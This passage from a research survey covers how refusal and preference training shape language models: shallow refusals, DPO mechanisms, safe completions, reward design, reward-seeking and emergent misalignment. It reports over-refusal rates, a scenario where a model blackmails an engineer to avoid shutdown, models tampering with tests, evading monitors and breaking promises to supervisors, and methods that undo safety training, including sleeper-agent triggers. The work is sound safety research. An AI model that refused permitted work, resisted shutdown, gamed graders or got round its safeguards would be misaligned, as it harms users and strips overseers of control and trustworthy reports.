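Over-refusal can be much worse in a single subject. On the leaderboard of RefusalBench, a set of biology prompts, Grok 4.20 refuses 3% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 refuses 33%. The accompanying paper, *RefusalBench* (2026), reports a rate of 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, though from only 12 harmless prompts, each tried five times. Refusal rates can also depend heavily on how prompts are framed. In the same paper, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all the biology prompts in their standard form and 87% in one alternative framing.

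### Alignment a few tokens deep

Refusal training can make a model less likely to begin a harmful answer without making it less likely to finish one it has begun. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, having begun, completes it with probability 0.9, so the whole answer has probability 0.63. If refusal training lowers the probability of beginning to 0.001 and doesn't change the probability of completion, the whole answer has probability 0.0009. But if anything brings the opening back, the model still completes the answer 90% of the time.

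Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training had changed Llama 2 and Gemma much more at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared each chat model with its base model, the version before safety training. At every token of the answer, they calculated the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ.

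In a second test, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from pretraining to continue a refusal once it had begun.

Little in ordinary training changes how the model behaves later in a response. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so there is almost nothing to penalize. The earlier problem of outputs too rare to sample therefore also occurs within a single response.

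Anything that gets the model past its usual opening can therefore bring back the harmful answer, whether an unusual prompt, different sampling settings or further fine-tuning. After six update steps on harmful examples, the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the early tokens changed most.

To make the refusals deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example response was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal, and the model trained only on the refusal. To preserve the model's other behavior, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses in several tests.

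| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Response starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Prompt includes text optimized to prevent a refusal | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Developer's sampling settings changed | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The new training slightly lowered the chat model's win rate in a standard comparison with an older model, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It helped most against the kind of failure practiced in training, and the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. This kind of training also doesn't solve over-refusal. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 with a similar method, its refusal rate on their closest harmless rewrites rose from 22% to 67%.

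For fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues proposed a loss that resists changes to the first few tokens. If a token's probability was $p_0$ in the safe model and is now $p$, the loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$\frac{2\,p_0^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}.$$

This weight works in the opposite direction to the one in NPO, starting at 1 and shrinking as the token becomes more likely. With $\beta$ set to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, the push falls to about 2% of its original strength once a token has become ten times as likely. For later tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the same increase leaves 89%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% without it. The model could still learn most of what it normally would from harmless datasets, although its accuracy on math problems reached only 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The method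 suits a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but it can't stop someone who has the model's weights and can choose a different loss.

These models are old, but the pattern has lasted. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. The staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful text more clearly as a harmful answer goes on. The distinction is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the model's turn. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore still represent it as harmful.

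### What preference training changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxic language, the unwanted behavior, inside a model after preference training. The model was GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each of its layers has 4,096 neurons, and an active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the model's internal state. The researchers first trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from that internal state, then found the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the classifier's toxic direction. Several of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

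DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' vectors barely changed. Tiny changes throughout the earlier layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated these neurons less. When Lee and colleagues made just seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

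*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, corrected part of this account. In the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three newer models, the researchers set the toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the improvement, depending on the model, so quieter toxic neurons don't explain most of it. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, slightly more than half of which reduced toxicity while the others increased it. The weights still changed very little, so the correction concerns how the bypass works and doesn't show that DPO removes the behavior.

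*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) disabled selected weights to study harmful answers. It found that alignment training made the weights that matter for harmful answers more compact and easier to separate from those that support harmless abilities, even though refusals remained easy to get around. Disabling those weights could stop a model from producing harmful content while leaving it able to recognize and explain such content. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of training on a model's internal state depends on the method. DPO can make the difference between preferred and rejected text harder to detect there, while KTO, another preference method, tends to preserve that difference or make it clearer.

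*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes most current alignment methods as "output suppressors". Its own method instead trains a model to erase the internal difference between toxic and harmless text. The paper reports that a model trained this way resists relearning better than models trained with methods that act only on the output.

### Safe completions

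When a model can only comply or refuse, its choice depends heavily on how harmful the request sounds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Surface wording can therefore cause missed refusals as well as unnecessary ones.

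Their alternative, which OpenAI used for its GPT-5 models, judges the answer instead of the request. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe but less detailed answer, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe examples from the training data. In reinforcement learning, one grader then scores the safety of each response from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

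$$r = h \times s.$$

A good refusal can count as helpful if it explains itself and offers something useful. Here are some invented scores for four responses to a harmful request:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful safe advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

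This reward never falls below zero, so strictly it withholds reward from unsafe answers, although Yuan and colleagues say it penalizes them. If the algorithm subtracts the average of these four rewards, about 0.29, it discourages both the bare refusal and the dangerous instructions. It also reinforces the minor violation, which is a weakness of multiplying the two scores.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and grading their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe overall on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the extra failures were probably less severe. One would expect both changes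 if training sometimes reinforces minor violations.

Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain is built into the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The human evaluation is more convincing because the reviewers didn't know which model wrote which answer and applied their own standards of safety. On prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time.

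Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which had ordinary refusal training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with mixed uses and by 10 on malicious ones. When the models gave unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking was also a more capable model with different training data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe completions.

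### Paying for silence, a refusal or a useful answer

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, compared several replacement responses within the same GRPO set-up. They tried to make Qwen2.5 models stop revealing facts about ten famous people, including Vincent van Gogh and Karl Marx. Ideally, a model would respond to a question about van Gogh with something useful about a broader topic, without giving away facts about him. They tested four rewards:

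- **Forbidden words:** 1 if the response contains none of a list of words linked to the person, and 0 otherwise.
- **Forbidden words, no refusals:** 0 for any forbidden word. Otherwise the reward runs from 0.4 for a clear refusal to 1 for a clear non-refusal.
- **Useful answer:** 0 for a refusal. A judge model gives other responses up to 1, with full marks only for useful information on a broader topic that reveals nothing about the person.
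- **Refusal:** the probability, according to a classifier, that the response is a refusal.

Each model had brief supervised fine-tuning on broader answers before GRPO. The table shows the percentage of responses to new questions that gave useful information on a broader topic, revealed facts about the person, or refused or avoided the question. A response can count in more than one column. Each figure is the median across the ten people.

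| Model size | Reward | Useful broader answer | Reveals facts | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Forbidden words | 1.7 | 0.8 | 99.2 |
| 1.5 billion | Forbidden words, no refusals | 97.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| 1.5 billion | Useful answer | 99.2 | 3.3 | 60.8 |
| 1.5 billion | Refusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 billion | Forbidden words | 95.8 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| 7 billion | Forbidden words, no refusals | 97.5 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
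| 7 billion | Useful answer | 98.3 | 1.7 | 77.5 |
| 7 billion | Refusal | 9.2 | 6.7 | 95.0 |

The forbidden-words reward only withholds credit for certain words. A refusal, a useful broader answer and a description of van Gogh that avoids those words all earn 1, so the reward doesn't determine which the model learns. The small model ended up refusing almost everything, while the large one kept answering and still revealed facts half the time. Only the useful-answer reward reliably produced broad answers that revealed little. Its high figures in the last column are less worrying than they look, because changing the subject counts as avoidance.

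Models also exploited loopholes in the more specific rewards. Some avoided being classified as refusing by writing general text about AI policies. Some of the largest models, when rewarded for refusing, wrote short fragments about the person, which the classifier wrongly labeled as refusals.

The useful-answer reward worked only because the model had already practiced such answers during the initial fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, the larger models nearly always answered with facts about the person, so GRPO had little to compare. Training with the useful-answer reward then worked for five of the ten people in the smallest model (half a billion parameters) and for none in the largest. Models given only the initial fine-tuning still revealed facts in 55% to 98% of their responses.

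Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation favored the useful-answer reward by teaching the kind of response that this reward reinforces. They also trained each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. A standard unlearning benchmark would not have shown most of the contrast between the rewards. In the 3-billion-parameter model, all four rewards lowered the benchmark's measure of remembered facts, whether the model had learned to give useful answers or to refuse nearly everything.

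## Learning a prohibition or learning a positive aim

In the experiment by Balbastre and colleagues, the forbidden-words reward only ruled answers out, while the useful-answer reward gave the model a definite aim. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a similar difference affects what a model learns to value. In his view, penalizing a model whenever it harms someone leaves it with a weak, isolated rule, whereas rewarding it for helping people gives it an aim that grows stronger with practice.

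The argument depends on three premises: a penalty applies only when the unwanted behavior occurs, training strengthens whatever computation avoided the penalty, and a prohibition gives the model no reason to defend it later. Turner offered the third as a guess. The coding model that sometimes tampers with its tests is a convenient case for checking all three.

### Where a penalty can act

As tampering becomes rarer, a penalty for it is applied less often. A reward for repairing bugs seems to be given more often as the model succeeds, because each success makes further successes more likely.

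That contrast mostly disappears once the algorithm subtracts a baseline, because equal scores then produce no update. The model therefore learns nothing more from an aim that it always or never achieves, just as it learns nothing more from a prohibition that it never breaks. In either case, learning depends on how much the score still varies with what the model does.

The positive aim has a practical advantage because the developer can keep finding harder bugs. If the model repairs half of them, the average update in the two-output policy, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25. If the model tampers at a rate of one in a thousand, the average update is about 0.001, 250 times smaller. To keep training the prohibition, the developer needs tasks on which the model still tampers. Penalizing tampering in a fixed dataset avoids this need but risks shifting probability to other outputs.

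### What a score strengthens

Turner thinks of reward as a force that shapes the computations leading up to it, and warns against assuming that the model is trying to obtain it. Suppose the coding model makes four attempts at a task, and the developer either penalizes tampering (a score of −1, with 0 for everything else) or rewards repairs (a score of 1, with 0 for everything else). GRPO gives these advantages:

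| Attempt | Penalty for tampering | Reward for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that editing the tests would leave the bug in place, then repairs it | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Suspects that someone checks the test files, then gives up | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Never notices the test files, then submits a wrong fix | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Tampers with the tests | −1.73 | −0.58 |

The penalty strengthens three different lines of thought equally, because none of them led to tampering. The reward is more selective, since repairing the bug takes more than not tampering. But it selects for successful repairs, and for good motives only by chance. If the model that suspected a check had repaired the bug, the reward would have strengthened its suspicion too.

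The perfect-labels experiment supports this premise. Fine-tuning on honest programs made GPT-4o-mini hack more, probably because the reasoning that preceded the programs focused on passing the tests. In a later comment on Azarbal and colleagues' work, Turner counted the result as a success for the 2022 view, which had inspired the experiment. One reader replied that the result supports a narrower claim, that training strengthens the reasoning a model writes down. Turner's claim also covers the model's internal computation, where the gradient favors whatever change most easily makes the output more likely. That change may not strengthen the computation that produced the output. The reader still thought Turner was largely right.

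The sign of the score can't be what makes a lesson weak or strong, because a reward signal is a number. The model doesn't experience a −1 as a punishment, and scoring repairs 0 and everything else −1 would produce exactly the right-hand column of the table. Turner's contrast still holds as a difference between scoring whether the model did one forbidden thing and scoring whether it achieved something.

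### Whether a prohibition can defend itself

Turner illustrates how an aim grows with the example of a baby who likes juice. The baby first learns to drink juice that is in front of it, then to turn toward juice nearby, and later to cross a room to get some. Each skill leads to more juice, which trains the next skill, until the child can make plans that involve juice. A rule against killing doesn't develop this way. When it works, nothing happens that would train it further, so it stays simple while the model's other aims become more sophisticated. In pursuing those aims, the model may then find plans in which the killing is not obvious enough to trigger the rule.

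A coding model asked to fix a bug, with a rule against editing test files, might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which the rule doesn't mention. A model that aims to repair the bug has a reason to reject this trick, because the bug would still be there. The aim has to be the right one, though, because the trick would achieve the aim of passing the tests.

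Some prohibitions require skill. To avoid eating moldy food, a person may have to check the refrigerator, throw things out, shop and cook, and each of those steps can be reinforced separately. A strong prohibition could also lead a model to plan ahead so that it never faces a tempting choice. The premise is therefore doubtful for rules that take work to follow, though it seems true of easy ones.

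### Three models that never cheat

Suppose three coding models finish training without ever having tampered with a test. The rule-keeper dislikes cheating. The score-watcher avoids cheating wherever someone might score it. The problem-solver prefers solving the task, and tampering doesn't solve it. (These words are shorthand for whatever best predicts each model's choices.) Nothing in their training records tells them apart, but they should behave differently in new situations:

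| Situation | Rule-keeper | Score-watcher | Problem-solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will score the result | Doesn't tamper | May tamper to save effort | Doesn't tamper |
| The model believes the grader rewards tampering | Doesn't tamper | Tampers | Doesn't tamper |
| No honest repair exists | Reports failure | Does whatever it expects to score best | Keeps trying or reports failure |
| A shortcut passes the tests, leaves the bug and breaks no clear rule | May take it | Takes it if it scores well | Rejects it |
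| The original repair is online, but the rules forbid looking it up | Doesn't look | Looks if it expects no penalty | May look, because the repair works |

The last row shows that a positive aim isn't always safer. If a forbidden method really solves the task, only a model that has learned to follow the rule would avoid it.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training can't select among these models. A motivation gains influence to the extent that it causes behavior that training reinforces, so motivations that cause the same behavior are reinforced equally. Which one develops then depends on other factors, such as what the model learned in pretraining, how simple the motivation is and how much reasoning it takes to act on. A model could also develop a mixture, with one motivation active in coding and another in chat. *Shaping the exploration of the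 motivation-space matters for AI safety* likewise argues that training determines motivations less fully than actions, and treats this as both an opportunity and a risk.

The three no longer earn equal reward when the grader makes mistakes. If a monitor misses one kind of tampering, a score-watcher that can recognize the gap will tamper in that way and earn more reward than the other two. Training then favors the score-watcher, whichever of the three the developer intended.

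### Which treatment favors which model

When reward is withheld for tampering, tampering and honest failure both score zero, so training reinforces only repairs. This suits a model that aims to solve the problem and one that aims for a high score equally well, and it gives the model no reason to treat tampering as worse than failing.

A penalty makes that distinction, which should help the rule-keeper. But in a group with no repair, it reinforces every honest failure along with the reasoning before it, whether the model wrote that tampering would be dishonest or that someone might notice. A penalty also reveals the most about what the monitor catches, which is what a score-watcher needs to know. Wong and colleagues found a weak tendency for models to evade monitors more often when the monitors gave them more information, which fits this concern.

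Filtering removes caught attempts from the training data, so the model learns less about the monitor from them. It doesn't teach a rule against tampering either, and the remaining outputs can still contain thoughts about cheating.

These are predictions from the update rule. Wong and colleagues compared penalty and filtering by how often the models hacked, and that rate can't show why a model refrained.

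A penalty can teach more than avoidance. Zhu and colleagues found that training some models only by penalizing wrong answers improved their mathematics. This is consistent with Turner's argument. When a grader penalizes every wrong answer, a model can avoid the penalty only by being right, so the prohibition amounts to a positive aim. A model penalized for tampering, however, can avoid the penalty by failing the task honestly.

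### Measuring a preference for the score

The second row of the table suggests an experiment in which researchers change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran this experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

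Simply telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because capable models often recognize that they are being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as fact.

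One such belief would be ambiguous. A model that reads that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. They trained two copies of each model, with the preferences swapped in the second. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, $f$ is a style and $\neg f$ is its opposite, the measure is

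$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model uses style $f$. If a model uses it 70% of the time when the grader prefers it and 30% when the other party does, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the other party has a negative gap. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please one known party each, and on short Python tasks the largest gap always pointed to the right one.

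Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences among the other parties changed little. Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it couldn't complete without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
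|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference, so a model that followed its developer would have shown the reverse pattern. The late checkpoint looks much more like the score-watcher than like either of the others. In one evaluation, a late checkpoint that had to produce a random odd number answered 4 after it came across stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers.

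This is strong evidence for the objection that rewards can teach bad lessons too. Turner argued in 2022 that models would not come to care mainly about reward, partly because a learner forms its values before it knows what reward is. Turner has since withdrawn that reason, because language models are exposed to the idea of reward in pretraining and can reason about it from the first step of reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, since the measure also detects models that please the grader as a means to something else.

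Training on reward hacking made the preference stronger. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned hacking less thoroughly.

A model that tries to score well with its grader is hard to correct by withholding reward, penalizing or filtering. While it predicts the grader correctly, it does nothing a monitor would flag. When it guesses wrong and receives a penalty, it may learn only what the grader penalizes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, warns that training against misbehavior may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its preferences.

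### Rules with and without reasons

If scores can't determine a model's motives, developers might teach the motives directly. Character training does this with documents and examples that describe how the model should behave, usually based on a written set of principles called a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether including reasons helps. It used fictional scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

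Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios, filtered so that the AI always behaved well, reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses the AI explained why it was declining, and training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3%. This is nearly the reverse of the perfect-labels experiment. In both cases the final actions were good, and the reasoning produced by a deleted instruction strongly affected what the model learned.

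A smaller dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, brought misbehavior down to about 1% with three million tokens. Scenarios that resembled the test took 85 million tokens to do the same. However, Claude had rewritten each answer in the smaller dataset to fit its constitution, and without that step misbehavior was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the reasons may not account for all of the benefit.

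Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of character training lasted through reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning they used rewarded harmless behavior. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested what happens when rewards oppose the model's character. It cites an earlier experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues, where models that learned the values behind their rules were less likely to reinterpret those rules as an excuse to break them. That experiment did not then reward the models for breaking the rules.

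Khursheed and colleagues wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. All three had the same five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One gave no reasons for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to American interests. After character training, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward either harmful answers to requests in a particular format or cheating on coding tasks.

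The models learned to break their rules in both cases, and the reasons made little difference. Halfway through the training on harmful requests, the character-trained models gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other prompts still left the final rate at 65%. A model whose character training had left out the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so the delay didn't come from that rule.

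Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The higher figure suggests that the character-trained models still had a rule against harm, and it resembles Turner's prediction that a model would find a way around a prohibition to pursue its other aims. It doesn't necessarily mean that character training made the models more devious, because a model without such a rule has nothing to argue its way past and can treat the request as an ordinary problem.

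Such arguments could help a monitor notice that a model is learning to break its rules. Developers should be wary of punishing them, because Baker and colleagues, whom Khursheed and colleagues cite, found that penalizing visible signs of bad intent taught models to hide them. In the coding experiment, however, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on one of two sets of tasks.

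Some of the trained character survived where the new rewards didn't oppose it. After learning to cheat at coding, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model on short written tasks. An arbitrary preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both kinds of training, while a preference for America often weakened.

That last result complicates the comparison of reasons, because loyalty to America was meant to support the other rules in the third constitution. Such loyalty also offers little reason to care about the person a harmful answer might hurt. A constitution based on protecting people would be a fairer test of Turner's advice. Khursheed and colleagues also ran character training only once per constitution, on a single small model, and rewarded rule-breaking far more openly than a developer would by accident. Their results still limit what can be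 concluded from the work of Li, Kutasov and their colleagues, who did not test whether the reasons they taught would survive training that rewarded breaking the rules.

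## Whether suppressed behavior comes back

The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained lost most of their resistance to harmful requests once further training rewarded harmful answers. Suppressed behavior can also return without further training, when a prompt differs from the ones the developer tested. These two possibilities need separate tests, because a model may behave well on every prompt tested but relearn the behavior after a few hundred examples, or it may resist relearning but misbehave whenever a particular cue appears.

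### The same weights with a different prompt

Much of the evidence on changed prompts comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code.

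In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common remedies remove this misalignment or only confine it to certain prompts. To test the remedy of diluting bad examples with good ones, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They also asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer in a template, as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it makes the prompt look like the coding data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

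| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Standard questions | With the coding template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment that the template could bring out, but a developer who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that dilution worked.

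Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on insecure code shifts a model's behavior in general and also ties bad behavior to features of the training prompts. Diluting the insecure code with ordinary chat counteracts the general shift but does little about the tie to coding, because the chat contains no coding prompts with good answers. The tie also appeared without dilution. In the original experiments, where GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, coding cues raised its rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

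The cue that triggers the behavior can also be a topic. When 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A filter that misses some bad documents leaves a similar mixture, so good answers to general questions are weak evidence that the filter caught enough.

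Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. With the coding template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or roughly ten in 2,400 over three training runs, compared with about one without the template. The original GPT-4o gave none, so a trace of the behavior survived, but far less than the 22.3% left by dilution.

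The gap can be much larger in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues summarize a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

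An older example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. Part of the reason is probably that the behavior doesn't appear without the trigger, so on-policy training has nothing to penalize. The later results show that a similar dependence on cues can develop without anyone planting a trigger.

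### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples in the training data but changes their prompts. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, trains the model, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Azarbal and colleagues did nearly the reverse in the perfect-labels experiment. They removed a request to cheat from the prompts paired with honest answers, which made cheating more common.

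In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model would learn to do both. But when every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though often still in capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Training on a token raises its logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters less surprising, so the model still learns them.

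The same method works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, one of insecure code, one of reward hacking and one of unpopular tastes in art and music. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment that each dataset otherwise caused. The content of the instruction matters, because a similar one that didn't mention the flaw in the code didn't have this effect.

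An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, inoculated and trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The highest rate of misaligned answers under any of the prompts was 31%.

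In another of their experiments, the training data gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona that appeared when a prompt asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to such prompts. Nine of ten inoculated models rarely or never did so without a system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before the user's message). With the inoculation prompt in place, the rate was nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of it revived the persona.

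Reusing an inoculation prompt after training causes less misalignment if the model trained on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When the model had written the false answers itself, reusing the prompt produced misaligned answers to 11.6% of the standard questions, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the false answers also lowered the rate under the inoculation prompt, from 6.3% to 3.1%.

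These differences may explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success. They used inoculation during on-policy reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Their tests didn't include the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models would behave with it. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation in training Claude.

It is hard to guess from a prompt's wording alone whether it will bring a behavior back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured the model's internal state just before it began its answer. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Other prompts fell in between, and they brought back more of the behavior the closer they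 put the model to its state during training. The rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts.

The difference was greater when the suppressed behavior was writing in capitals. Its return had a correlation of 0.90 with similarity of internal states and −0.24 with similarity of text. These correlations could help a developer choose which prompts to test, but they don't establish that the internal state causes the return, since Kwon and colleagues did not change the state directly.

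Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, changed the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing directions associated with reckless speakers from those states throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misalignment. Adding the directions back to the edited model's internal state revived it as strongly as in an unedited model. Nadaf proposes adding directions back as a test of whether a treatment has removed a behavior or only suppressed it. The failed edits all used the same method of translating the directions into weights, so a better edit might still succeed.

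### Relearning after SFT, GRPO and PEARL

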